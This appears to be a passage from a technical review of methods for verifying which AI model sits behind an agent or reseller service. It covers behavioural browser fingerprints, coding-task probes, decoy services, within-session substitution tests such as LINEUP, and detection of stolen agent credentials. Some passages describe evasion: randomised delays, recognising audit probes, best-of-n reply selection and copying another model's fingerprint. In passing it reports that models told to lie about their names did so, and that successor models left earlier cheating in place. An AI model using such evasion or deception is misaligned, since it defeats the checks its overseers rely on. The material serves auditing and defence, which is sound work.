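These rates need confirmation. White and colleagues also report thresholds for a looser limit of 10% false accepts, where the false reject rate for 50 pairs is 23.9%. Allowing more false accepts cannot raise the lowest achievable false reject rate, so either the two sets of figures come from different ways of combining the scores or one set is wrong.

Their experiment with long conversations is more discouraging for monitoring a session. They cut 24-turn conversations with one model into pieces of three turns. Pieces from the first six turns gave an AUROC of 0.87, but later pieces gave 0.77, and a majority vote over them raised this only to 0.81. If another model took over partway through, its writing would be in the later turns, where the method works least well.

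White and colleagues also tested the method on real services. On five airlines' chat assistants, it scored 0.87 from one pair of conversations, after they had removed the airlines' names and the first message and randomized the flight details. On suspected scammers, it scored 0.96, partly because it recognized copied scripts, and 0.81 after they removed messages that appeared in both conversations. An agent that quotes the same supplier's terms in every session could inflate test scores in the same way.

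A company can apply this method even to an agent it has never enrolled. But a mismatch doesn't show what caused it, and the company may simply have revised the system prompt.

### Clicks, scrolls and pauses

While the purchasing agent browses a supplier's website, it may write only search terms. The website's owner can still record what the agent does on each page, and these records contain much more information about the model than the network addresses and device details that a login service checks.

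Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested whether they contain enough to identify it. They added a script to each page that logged every click, scroll, keypress and page change, with its time to the millisecond. Fourteen models then worked through two sets of questions on Wikipedia and two sets of shopping tasks on Amazon. All of them used the same harness, which showed the model screenshots and carried out its actions. From each session, the researchers calculated 41 features:

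| Type of feature | Examples |
|---|---|
| Volume | Number of clicks, scrolls and pages visited |
| Timing | Time to the first action, average pause, variation in pauses, slowing down in the second half |
| Scrolling | Greatest depth, changes of direction |
| Click position | Spread across the screen, share of clicks near the top |
| Navigation | Use of the back button, share of clicks on links |
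| Keys | Share of keypresses that are Enter, Tab, arrows and the like |

The best classifier was XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each meant to correct the errors of the ones before. The researchers measured its performance with the F1 score. For one model, this combines precision P (the share of sessions attributed to the model that are really its own) with recall R (the share of its sessions that the classifier finds):

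F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all 14 models. On complete sessions it ranged from 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the task, while guessing would score about 0.07.

The higher figure in the abstract, up to 96%, is the F1 score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. Another model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, scored 45% on one of the shopping sets. The company can't choose which model a dishonest provider will substitute, so the average is a better guide to how well a detector would perform.

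The detector also needs a good deal of activity before it becomes useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave the classifier only the first part of each test session and averaged the results over the four tasks:

| Events observed | Mean macro-F1 | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.23–0.34 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.26–0.34 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.37–0.77 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Complete session | 0.75 | 0.72–0.79 |

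Typing a 20-letter search can produce 20 events, so 50 events may correspond to only a handful of tool calls. The figures for short sessions may also be too pessimistic, because the classifier learned from complete sessions, and a total of four clicks means something different after ten events than at the end of a session. A classifier trained on equally short pieces might do better. Even so, an agent that opens a page, clicks "pay" and leaves would give the website's owner very little evidence of which model it runs on.

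### When the browser fingerprint breaks

The most informative features measured timing, especially how much the pauses varied and how long the agent took to begin. To test whether irregular timing could disguise an agent, Lugoloobi and colleagues inserted random delays between actions. The original classifier's accuracy dropped sharply, but a classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of the lost accuracy by relying more on click positions and the use of keys.

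The study treats the website's owner as an adversary who wants to know which attacks will work on the visiting model. If a company instead uses the delays to recognize its own agent, a busy server or a slow network could change them and set off an alarm even though the provider has not changed the model.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested part of this concern by running three open models on two inference engines, the software that runs a model on a server. A classifier trained on only one engine scored 0.83 to 0.84 on the other, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 when trained on both. They did not vary the graphics processors or the location of the servers.

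Other changes did more damage, as these macro-F1 scores show:

| What changed after enrollment | Models | No change | After the change | After enrolling both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 6 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Task on the same website | 14 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Website | 14 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.26–0.30 | No result |
| Instructions on how to browse | 4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.89–0.91 |

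Guessing among six models would score about 0.17, so the fingerprint no longer worked when the harness changed. The second harness, Browser Use, gave the model the text of each page as well as screenshots, so the same model could receive different information and had different ways to act on it.

The average scores for a change of task hide some near-total failures. The classifier identified Qwen3.5-27B with an F1 score of 91% on one set of Wikipedia questions and 97% on the other. When it was trained on one set and tested on the other, the score fell below 2% in both directions. Both sets involve looking up facts on the same website, so the model's behavior probably didn't change that much between them. The classifier may have learned something peculiar to each batch of sessions, such as the speed of the server.

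In the test of browsing instructions, the prompt told the agents to begin with one short search, inspect the results in order and avoid returning to pages. A classifier trained on sessions with the original prompt became less accurate, but one retrained on the new sessions still distinguished the models easily, with a macro-F1 of 0.955, higher than before. An operator who rewrites an agent's instructions will therefore probably need to enroll it again, but a uniform procedure is unlikely to make all models look alike.

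Recognizing that a model was unfamiliar was much harder than choosing among familiar ones. The researchers left out each model in turn and tested whether the classifier could separate its sessions from those of the other 13. The AUROC exceeded 0.60 for most models, which is not much better than guessing, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when it was included in training, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four tasks, which means the detector usually rated its sessions as less unfamiliar than those of the models it was trained on. A model that is easy to identify in a closed-set test may therefore be hard to detect when it is missing from the training set.

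### LIDAR's three pairs of coding tasks

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem of changing tasks by setting every agent the same ones. Their system, LIDAR, gives a coding agent three small programming jobs, each in two versions:

| Probe pair | Job | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIFY | Fix a function that mishandles text consisting only of spaces | The prompt does not mention tests | The prompt tells the agent to run the tests and report the result |
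| RECOVER | Run the tests, fix a function that recognizes even numbers, and confirm that the tests pass | The tests run normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error |
| RESOLVE | Convert usernames to lowercase without changing the tests | The tests agree with the instructions | One test requires the original capitals |

Several models may write the same correct program but take different steps. In one run of the first VERIFY task, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it. MiniMax M3 looked for other uses of the function and ran the tests, explaining its steps as it worked.

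Each sample consists of six runs, one for each version of each job. Of the 272 numbers that describe it, 144 record behavior in particular versions, such as whether the agent tested the program after its last edit. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations, over the six runs, of measures such as how often the agent repeated an action. LIDAR keeps the results for A and B separate because their difference would lose information. For example, it would be zero both for an agent that always tests its work and for one that never does. The features exclude response times, so a slow server should affect them less than it affects the browser fingerprint.

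To score a new sample x, LIDAR first puts all the features on a common scale. For model c, let x_ci be enrollment sample i and μ_c the average of the model's n_c samples. LIDAR moves each sample most of the way toward that average,

m_ci = μ_c + 0.25 (x_ci − μ_c),

which reduces the influence of odd runs but keeps some of the variation between them. It then measures the distance from the new sample to each of these points:

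d_ci² = (x − m_ci)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m_ci).

The matrix Σ describes how the features vary, separately and together, between samples from the same model. A feature that jumps around from one sample to the next therefore counts for little, and two features that always move together do not count twice. The score for model c is

s_c(x) = log [ (1/n_c) Σᵢ exp(−d_ci² / 8) ],

where the sum runs over the model's enrollment samples. The highest score wins.

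LIDAR identified the right model out of 24 in 91.4% of samples in the OpenCode harness, 98.9% in OpenHands and 96.3% in mini-swe-agent. The best of three existing methods, all of which compare written responses, scored 77%, 81% and 67%. The mini-swe-agent result is the most convincing because Wang and colleagues chose LIDAR's settings using the other two harnesses and did not adjust them for mini-swe-agent, although LIDAR still needed new enrollment data from that harness.

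The evidence for a model's identity was spread across many habits. In a typical correct identification, the strongest group of related features supplied only 10% to 12% of the evidence, and it took 25 to 31 groups to account for 80%. Removing the RESOLVE pair lowered accuracy the most of the three, by about seven percentage points.

The open-set test was harder. Wang and colleagues enrolled 16 models, used four others to train a second detector to recognize unfamiliar models, and held out the last four for the test. LIDAR accepted and correctly identified 71% to 76% of the samples from enrolled models, and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of the samples from unfamiliar ones. These rates give the balanced accuracy of about 80%.

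At these rates, the purchasing company would fail to confirm an honest provider's claim in roughly one in four audits. A substitute would pass somewhat less often than the false accept rate suggests, because LIDAR would have to mistake it for the claimed model, not just any enrolled model. However, a cheaper model from the same family may well resemble the one it replaces. Dividing the calibration data differently cut false accepts to 2.5%, but LIDAR then accepted and correctly named only 59% of the samples from enrolled models.

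LIDAR also runs every probe in a fresh session, and each sample in these experiments came from one model. Wang and colleagues did not test a switch during a session, where the new model would continue from the previous model's history and might lose some of its own fingerprint. They also did not test a provider that recognizes the probes, answers them with the genuine model and sends the company's invoices to a cheaper one. A successful audit directly tests only six short coding sessions, so it is indirect evidence about the session in which the agent pays.

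### Making an agent reveal more

A tester who can influence the agent's work can provoke behavior that helps identify the model. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) does this by causing errors. It asks the agent to copy an awkward string into a tool call, such as "ID-892" with an invisible character before the digits. Models divide text into tokens differently, and some mangle the string and produce a tool call that the harness cannot read. The harness returns an error message, and the model tries again.

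In their example, two sizes of Llama 3 made the same initial mistake. The smaller one tended to cut the string short, which caused another error, while the larger one more often rewrote the troublesome character correctly and succeeded. AgentTrace describes such a sequence with a Markov chain, in which each repair depends on the one before. For an initial error E and repairs r₁, r₂, …, the probability under model M is

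P(E | M) × P(r₁ | E, M) × P(r₂ | r₁, E, M) × …

The tester estimates these probabilities from known models, then chooses the model that makes the observed sequences most likely. An adjustment keeps long sequences from dominating the result.

Zhao and colleagues tested six models, five of which were instructed to pose as the sixth, GPT-4o. AgentTrace identified the model correctly 96.0% of the time with 50 strings, 92.8% with 10 and 65.2% with one. The order of the repairs mattered, since counting each type of repair without regard to order gave an accuracy of 77.0%. Using only the initial error, the method could not distinguish the two Llama models, because they divide text into tokens identically.

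A classifier based on writing style scored only 29.6% in the same test. It recognized GPT-4o 94% of the time, but none of the five impostors more than 24% of the time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system prompt easily overwrites a model's style. The result may depend on the task, because an agent that mostly copies strings writes very little prose for a style classifier to analyze.

A more practical weakness of AgentTrace is that it relies on models making mistakes. The six models in the experiment were old by late 2026. A harness that automatically corrects the format of tool calls could remove many of the errors, and one that stops after the first failure would leave no repairs to analyze.

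In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) obtain better evidence without provoking errors. To find out which models and harnesses hackers use, they built decoy services that attacking agents would try to break into. To get a decoy's credentials, an agent has to state which model it is and write several short texts, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing a change. The title refers to the biblical word whose pronunciation revealed where a speaker came from.

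Asking for the model's name gave the right answer in 84% to 90% of runs with 15 models, as long as the researchers ignored placeholders and the names of retired models. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. However, a provider that substitutes a model can tell it to lie about its name, so the texts are more relevant to the purchasing company.

The researchers compared these texts by tf-idf and cosine similarity, using sequences of two to five characters. From the writing alone, they named the right model in 36% to 54% of runs, depending on the service and on whether the task or harness was new. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. When they combined the writing with declared names, accuracy rose to 90% to 92%, mostly because of the names.

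In a further test, they instructed six models to give a false name. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while the writing classifier's accuracy fell only from 81% to 77%. The 77% is higher than the earlier figures partly because this test was easier, with one task that the classifier had already seen. But the drop of only four points shows that telling a model to hide its name did little to hide its style. A provider could still go further and tune a model to copy another's fingerprint.

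Pasquini and colleagues also found that writing reveals little about the harness, so they designed separate probes for it. Some harnesses hide passwords before the model sees them, each in a different way. If an agent tries to log in with a shortened password, how it was shortened can reveal the harness. The decoy also leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and checks whether the agent's requests arrive together or one at a time. Fixed rules based on these signs correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

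These harness probes could help detect credential takeover. If an intruder used the purchasing agent's stolen keys from a different harness, a service receiving the requests might notice the change even if the model was the same.

### Choices in enrolling an agent

The browser results and LIDAR's design both support keeping one template for each combination of model and harness. Pooling two harnesses in one classifier worked in the browser study, but macro-F1 was up to seven points lower than with separate training. A company that runs its own harness knows which one is in use, so it has no reason to accept that loss. It should still pool the different jobs the agent does in that harness. For the purchasing agent, the enrollment data should cover reading mail, comparing offers and paying invoices, preferably both when the provider's servers were busy and when they were quiet.

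The amount of data in the experiments varied enormously:

| Source | Enrollment data for each model | Evidence per decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 10,000 responses | One response | 97.1% among 5 models |
| White and colleagues | About 1,000 conversations per system prompt | One conversation | 98% among 6 models |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 75 to 150 sessions per task | One session | Macro-F1 of 0.73–0.79 among 14 models |
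| Wang and colleagues | 90 runs per harness | Six runs | 91–99% among 24 models |
| Zhao and colleagues | 50 awkward strings | 10 strings | 92.8% among 6 models |
| Pasquini and colleagues, writing only | Six attack runs per harness | One run | 36–54% among 15 models |

To identify a model from its actions, about 50 runs per model seems a reasonable start. The browser classifier came close to its best performance with less than a third of the training sessions, or about 50 for most tasks. LIDAR reached 94.0% with nine samples, or 54 runs, against 95.1% with all 90. That many runs is enough to tell enrolled models apart under stable conditions, but measuring a false accept rate well below 1% would take far more.

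The data must also come from the right model. Wang and colleagues enrolled models through designated endpoints they trusted. If the purchasing company instead enrolled its agent through a reseller that had already switched the model, the template would describe the substitute, and the genuine model would appear to be the substitute.

The company also has to decide whether to observe the agent's behavior passively or give it special tasks. Passive observation adds no model calls and covers the session that matters, but the evidence may arrive too late and depends on what the agent is doing. Special tasks give comparable evidence on demand, but they require extra runs, and a provider may recognize them.

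One compromise, based on the decoy services, is to build the request for evidence into the agent's normal work. The company's payment tool could require a written reason for each payment, and the harness could check the writing before it releases the money. Nobody has tested this on a purchasing agent, and a single explanation would probably be weak evidence, given the 36% to 54% for writing alone. But the check would happen before the payment, and the provider could not avoid it by treating audits differently from ordinary work.

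## Checking whether the agent was replaced during a session

Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model that takes over partway through a session picks up some of the previous model's style from the text it inherits. A detector trained on ordinary conversations therefore often mistakes it for the original. Tian proposes having the genuine model continue the same session and comparing its replies with the suspect model's. This works fairly well for chat, but nobody has tested it on agents that make tool calls. There is even less evidence on credential takeover. Researchers have distinguished agents from people and from one another, but only across separate visits to a website.

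### Why a reseller would switch partway through

The services Tian studied keep no record of a conversation between calls, so the customer's software resends the whole history with each new message. Later turns (a turn is a message and its reply) therefore cost more than earlier ones. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens. A reseller that answered the first four turns with the model the customer had paid for, and the rest with a cheaper one, would save 52% to 61% of the bill. The purchasing agent's history would probably grow even faster, because it includes every supplier's messages and price list.

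Tian simulated such a reseller with two paid models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The substitutes were a cheaper model from each company (Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiniMax M3 and several open models. The conversations began with real requests to a chatbot. A small model wrote the user's later messages in advance, so they were the same whichever model replied. The auditor saw only the text, because a reseller could forge any technical data it sent with a reply.

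### The substitute takes on the earlier model's style

Tian first tried to detect the switch with a neural network trained to tell 11 models apart by their writing in ordinary conversations. The score of a reply y is the logarithm of the odds that the claimed model wrote it:

s(y) = log [ P(claimed model | y) / P(any other model | y) ].

The detector rejected a reply if its score fell below the lowest 5% of the claimed model's own scores at the fifth turn. (In practice, it rejected 6% to 10% of genuine replies.) The table shows the share of the substitute's replies that it caught at that turn, first in conversations that the substitute had conducted from the start and then after a handoff:

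| Paid model and substitute | Substitute's own conversation | After a handoff | After a handoff, detector retrained on handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, Haiku | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Sonnet, DeepSeek | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Sonnet, MiniMax | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Sol, Luna | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Sol, DeepSeek | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Sol, MiniMax | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Nearly half of Haiku's replies passed as Sonnet's after the handoff. Retraining recovered some of the lost accuracy for most pairs, but none when MiniMax replaced Sonnet. MiniMax was not in the detector's training data, although retraining did help when MiniMax replaced Sol. The loss also depends on which model the customer paid for. When that model was Sol, the detector lost little accuracy against Luna and DeepSeek, although a simpler detector based on word and letter counts lost a good deal against both.

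To find the cause, Tian changed the substitute's history while keeping the user's fifth message the same. Across ten pairs of models, an unaltered handoff raised the substitute's score by 6.52 on average, which multiplies the odds in favor of the claimed model by about 680. When another model paraphrased the earlier replies, the score fell by 2.73 or 4.33, depending on which model paraphrased them. Removing bullet points, bold type and other formatting accounted for 63% of the shift for substitutes from the same company, but 23% for open models.

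These results are consistent with imitation of style, but a model might also write more like itself when it reads prose like its own. Tian therefore had a third model rewrite the history. The substitute's replies then moved toward the third model, whose log odds rose by 1.96. This is the best evidence for imitation, because neither the claimed model nor the substitute had written that history. However, some rewrites lost important content, and excluding the doubtful ones reduced the effect to 1.14. Verbatim copying is unlikely to explain the shift, because masking the copied passages in DeepSeek's replies left it unchanged.

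A handoff may affect an agent's actions as well as its writing. Tian cites *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) as finding that behavior carries over when agents change models between tasks but keep their history. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested leading models on sessions where a weaker model had already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test. The leading models had to check the work, repair it and report honestly. They passed 81% of these tasks, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In many of the failures, the new model pointed out the cheating but left it in place.

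### Probes that accuse honest resellers

An auditor can avoid the problem of imitation by asking the model a standard test question, or probe. Models are bad at choosing random numbers, and the numbers they pick most often differ from model to model. Tian copied each conversation up to the fifth turn and then asked the model to flip a coin or pick a number. Using a threshold set on fresh conversations, Tian detected every substitute from its answers, with or without a handoff.

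Unfortunately, they also led to accusations against honest resellers. When Gemma-3-27B chose a random digit, it picked 3 in 94% of cases in a fresh conversation, but 7 in 77% of cases after a long one. A detector calibrated on fresh conversations therefore flagged the genuine Gemma in every long session. It also flagged the genuine MiniMax in 53% of long sessions, Haiku in 34%, Sonnet in 28% and Qwen3-32B in 24%. The rate was 15% or less for the other four models Tian tested.

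Calibrating on long conversations largely solves this problem, and the probes still caught 89% to 100% of substitutes. But a reseller can learn to recognize probes. A simple classifier identified 98% of them while mistaking 1% of ordinary requests for probes.

Both methods fail because a reply depends on the history that precedes it, and the auditor compares it with replies that have no such history.

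### Ranking the reply among genuine ones

LINEUP, the test that Tian proposes, uses references with the same history as the suspect reply. At each turn that the auditor wants to check, the auditor sends the full conversation to the model's official service m times and collects m genuine replies. The conversation includes everything the reseller has answered so far. The auditor then scores all the replies, for example with the log odds above, and calculates where the reseller's reply ranks:

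u = [ L + V (E + 1) ] / (m + 1).

Here L is the number of references with a lower score, E is the number with an equal score, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. With four references and no ties, u is between 0 and 0.2 if the reseller's reply has the lowest score of the five, between 0.2 and 0.4 if it has the second lowest, and so on. A small u means the reply looks less like the claimed model than that model's own replies do.

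If the reseller is honest, the same model wrote all five replies from the same history, so the reseller's reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. The random number V spreads u evenly within each place, so u is uniform between 0 and 1 for an honest reseller, whatever scoring method the auditor uses. A poor scoring method makes LINEUP miss more substitutes but doesn't produce more false alarms.

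One rank is weak evidence, so LINEUP combines the ranks from k turns with a statistic from the statistician Ronald Fisher:

F = −2 (ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln uₖ).

When u is uniform, −2 ln u follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the sum over k turns follows one with 2k. For four turns, an honest reseller exceeds 15.5 in only 5% of sessions. Suppose the auditor checks turns 5 to 8 with four references each (the ranks are invented):

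| Turn | References with a lower score | u | −2 ln u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 4.61 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.79 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.05 | 5.99 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.30 | 2.41 |
| Total | | | 16.80 |

The total is above 15.5, so the auditor rejects the reseller's claim. An honest reseller would get a total this high in about 3% of sessions. With so few references, the random draws matter a lot. If the draws at the same four places had given 0.18, 0.17, 0.19 and 0.35, the total would have been 12.4 and the session would have passed.

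The reseller cannot recognize the audit, because the audited messages are the customer's ordinary ones and the references come from the official service. LINEUP should also not flag a hijacked agent as a substituted one. If a supplier's email has redirected the purchasing agent, the genuine model receives the same email before it generates the references, so an honest reseller should still pass.

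### How many substitutes LINEUP catches

Tian fixed the hypotheses before generating the data for the main test, which used 80 honest sessions for each of the two paid models and 40 sessions for each of six pairs. With four references for each of turns 5 to 8, LINEUP wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions, a false reject rate of 0.056, and detected 81% of the substitutes. The average conceals large differences between pairs:

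| Substitute | Paid model | Detected by a fixed threshold | Detected by LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Sol | 97% | 97% |
| Luna | Sol | 93% | 97% |
| MiniMax | Sonnet | 95% | 93% |
| Haiku | Sonnet | 70% | 78% |
| DeepSeek | Sonnet | 62% | 62% |
| MiniMax | Sol | 42% | 57% |

The fixed threshold comes from honest sessions with the same settings, recorded at the same time as the suspect ones. With a good score, it does nearly as well as LINEUP, and LINEUP's main advantage is that it doesn't need these honest sessions. But with the weaker score, based on word and letter counts, LINEUP detected 75% of substitutes and the fixed threshold detected 55%.

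LINEUP needs several turns to work. With four references, u would fall below 0.05 only a quarter of the time even if a substitute's reply always ranked last, so a single turn can expose at most 25% of substitutes. Over four turns, the maximum rises to about 96%. This is a serious limitation for the purchasing agent, because a reseller could use the cheaper model for only the call that approves a payment. To remove the 25% limit, the auditor would need at least 19 references for that call.

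An audit of four turns takes 16 calls to the official service, four per turn, and costs about $0.45 for Sonnet or $0.12 for Sol. Each call includes the full history, so checking a turn costs roughly four times as much as buying it from the official service. A customer who uses a reseller to save money can therefore afford to check only a sample of sessions.

A reseller can make detection harder by replacing only some of the later replies. In tests that used open models in place of the paid one and eight references per turn, LINEUP detected every substitute after eight turns when the reseller replaced all the replies. It detected 78% to 79% of sessions with half the replies replaced, and 35% to 36% with a quarter replaced.

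A more determined reseller could generate several replies with the cheap model and send the one that looks most genuine. In a test that again used open models, choosing the best of eight replies by LINEUP's score reduced detection from 90% to 78%. This could still be profitable. At the prices Tian lists, Haiku output costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet output, so eight Haiku replies cost less than half as much as one Sonnet reply of the same length. However, the reseller needs to know the score to do this, and the auditor can keep it secret.

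A variant of LINEUP that compares many features of the replies instead of a single score caught every substitute after four turns, even when the reseller selected its replies. It also flagged 5% of honest sessions. Tian added this variant after seeing the main results, so it needs a fresh test, but it looks like the better choice for an auditor who can run the neural network it requires.

The references need the same settings as the suspect replies, and Tian recommends collecting them within the same minute. In an earlier run with references two to four days newer than the replies, LINEUP rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. Tian attributes this to the delay, but a test with a 5% error rate would reject three or more of 24 about 12% of the time by chance. Collecting the references promptly is still sensible, because providers change their models.

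The larger uncertainty is whether LINEUP works for agents. Tian ran a pilot in which the model received a long set of agent-style instructions and descriptions of five tools. LINEUP flagged 3% to 6% of honest sessions and detected 81% to 93% of substitutes. But the pilot did not execute the tools, and only 1% of replies contained a tool call. In a real session, the purchasing agent's next step might only be a request to open a particular message. If the reseller's model and all four references made the identical request, the scores would tie and u would be a random number, so the turn would contribute no evidence.

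LINEUP also needs a trustworthy source of genuine replies. A customer who suspects a reseller can usually get them from the vendor, but a customer who suspects the vendor of a closed model has no other source.

### Audits in separate conversations

Most other audits of model services send a batch of requests, each in a fresh conversation, and compare the answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. These audits would miss a reseller that switches models after the fourth turn, because the genuine model answers the first turn of every conversation. They are useful for detecting a simpler fraud, in which the reseller substitutes another model for whole conversations, and four of them show how much it matters which behavior is compared.

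Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the texts themselves. Their test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token or character. It then calculates

D = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the suspect) − 2 × (average similarity between them).

If both sets of replies come from the same model, D, the difference between them, should be close to zero. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as watermarking or compressed model weights. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models.

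Gao and colleagues' test also detects harmless changes. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added hidden system prompts to five genuine models. The test rejected the models in 10 of 15 trials, and for three of the five, a single space as the system prompt was enough to cause a rejection.

AgentProv compares choices of tools instead. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars with different names, and records which one the model calls. The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences between the reference's and the suspect's choice frequencies. To estimate how large a difference chance could produce, AgentProv shuffles the two sets of choices together 1,000 times and recalculates the statistic each time. It distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models and rejected a genuine model in 1 of the 15 trials with hidden prompts. This makes it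 the most promising of the four for agents, and it works even if the service returns only tool calls. However, a reseller that used GPT-4o for half the requests and GPT-4o-mini for the rest passed the test.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model with questions about obscure numerical facts, such as the height of a little-known mountain, that the genuine model answers consistently but other models often don't. The genuine model's answers can be wrong, as long as they are consistent. KBF flags a model if its answers differ from the recorded ones more often than the genuine model's own inconsistency could explain. The genuine Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from its recorded answers 1.3% of the time, while one reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" differed 43.8% of the time. KBF flagged seven of 28 services on six resellers' platforms, and six of those seven claimed to offer Claude models.

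The fourth audit is IRIS (unrelated to iris recognition), which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* presents. It uses random numbers and strings, and it can also estimate how many requests the reseller diverts. Suppose that a reseller replaces a fraction ε of the replies, and that a replaced reply has a probability q of giving the substitute away. The chance that m replies include no giveaway is (1 − εq)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the auditor needs about

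m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests. With ε = 0.1, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is 60. Halving the fraction replaced doubles the number of requests, at least when genuine replies almost never look like giveaways. In experiments with commercial models, IRIS needed roughly 8 requests to detect a reseller that replaced 40% of replies, 16 for 20%, 32 for 10% and 64 for 5%. When genuine replies do sometimes look suspicious, halving the fraction can quadruple the number.

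Detection also depends on which model is substituted. The audit in *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) detected Haiku in place of Claude Opus in every simulation when a quarter of the replies were replaced, but detected Luna in place of Opus in only 54%.

| Audit | Behavior compared | Size of an audit | Result in its developers' tests | Genuine models flagged in long conversations, according to Tian |
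|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text of replies | About 250 replies | Median 77.4% chance of detecting altered models | 55% to 100% of tests |
| KBF | Obscure facts | 105 to 681 questions | All 155 substitutions detected, no false alarms in 16 tests | 3% of sessions |
| IRIS | Random numbers and strings | 80 requests, for 30% replaced | 85% detected for the 218 of 272 pairs that were easiest to separate, 1.7% false alarms | More than 15% of sessions for five of nine models, with similar probes |
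| AgentProv | Choice of tools | 1,000 requests | All 630 pairs distinguished, no false alarms in 36 tests | Not tested |

KBF is the best of the four for use inside a long conversation. Tian's simplified version caught 97% of substitutes after a handoff, and its questions are hard for a reseller to recognize. But KBF needs enough facts that the genuine model recalls consistently, and one of the three models Tian tried had only six.

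According to *AgentProv*, 45.8% of 24 services failed the identity check in the market survey *Real Money, Fake Models*. That check used LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to a few set questions. When Fang and colleagues ran LLMmap on 16 genuine services, it wrongly flagged five. A second method, Gao and colleagues' test, broadly supported the survey's findings, but hidden prompts can also mislead that test. Substitution is clearly a problem among resellers, but 45.8% may be too high.

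### When someone else uses the agent's credentials

An intruder who takes over an agent's credentials usually doesn't need to continue its conversation. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes how stolen access tokens belonging to one company's chat agent, Salesloft Drift, exposed more than 700 companies in ten days. Such tokens are often easy to find. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for agents' tools, 2,117 of them valid.

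What changes when an intruder starts using the credentials depends on who or what the intruder is:

| Intruder | What should change | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| A person at a keyboard | Typing, mouse movement, pauses, network address | Kind of data requested, if the person is careful |
| A different agent | Harness, timing of requests, choice of tools | Writing style, if it continues the old history |
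| The same model in a copied harness | Network address, machine, data and accounts used | Writing style, habits of action |
| A script | Pauses, variety of actions | Form of individual requests, if the script copies them |

Given Tian's findings, writing style is the least reliable of these signals when an intruder has stolen the session's history as well as its keys, because a different model with that history would tend to imitate the agent's writing. Having the history would not change the intruder's harness or network connection.

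Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, recorded visits to their own website, including the timing and headers of requests, how each visitor's software set up its encrypted connection, and clicks, keypresses and mouse movements. Using all of these signals, a simple classifier distinguished six browsing agents from one another, from human visitors and from ordinary web crawlers without error. Three of the agents, AutoGen, Skyvern and Browser Use, ran on the same model, so the classifier must have distinguished them by their harnesses. But an intruder can do a lot of damage in three requests, and after that many the classifier's F1 score was only a little above 60%.

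*FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with people as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. Browser details were less helpful because several agents shared the same ones. The internet company Akamai reports that agents often pause for two to three seconds between mouse actions. However, its detector mistook people for agents if they opened a page, clicked one link and left. An intruder who knows exactly which payment to make might behave the same way.

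Some of the evidence for telling people from agents is weaker than it looks. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent data came from other sessions. A detector may have partly learned the difference between the activities, much as Eberz's eye-movement system treated a change of screen as a change of person.

All of these experiments compare separate visits, each made by a single visitor. No published experiment appears to test whether a detector notices when a person or a second agent takes over an agent's session partway through. A useful experiment would start with a genuine agent, hand its session to an intruder at a known moment, and measure how many actions intruders completed before being detected and how many intruders were never detected.

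Until someone does this, operators have to rely on signs that security teams already use to detect stolen accounts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulates several, including an unfamiliar device, use of one account in two distant cities within minutes, and a program that calls a function it has never called before. These seem well suited to an agent that always runs on the same machines and does the same job. Work at odd hours, another of the simulated signs, is much less informative for an agent that runs around the clock.

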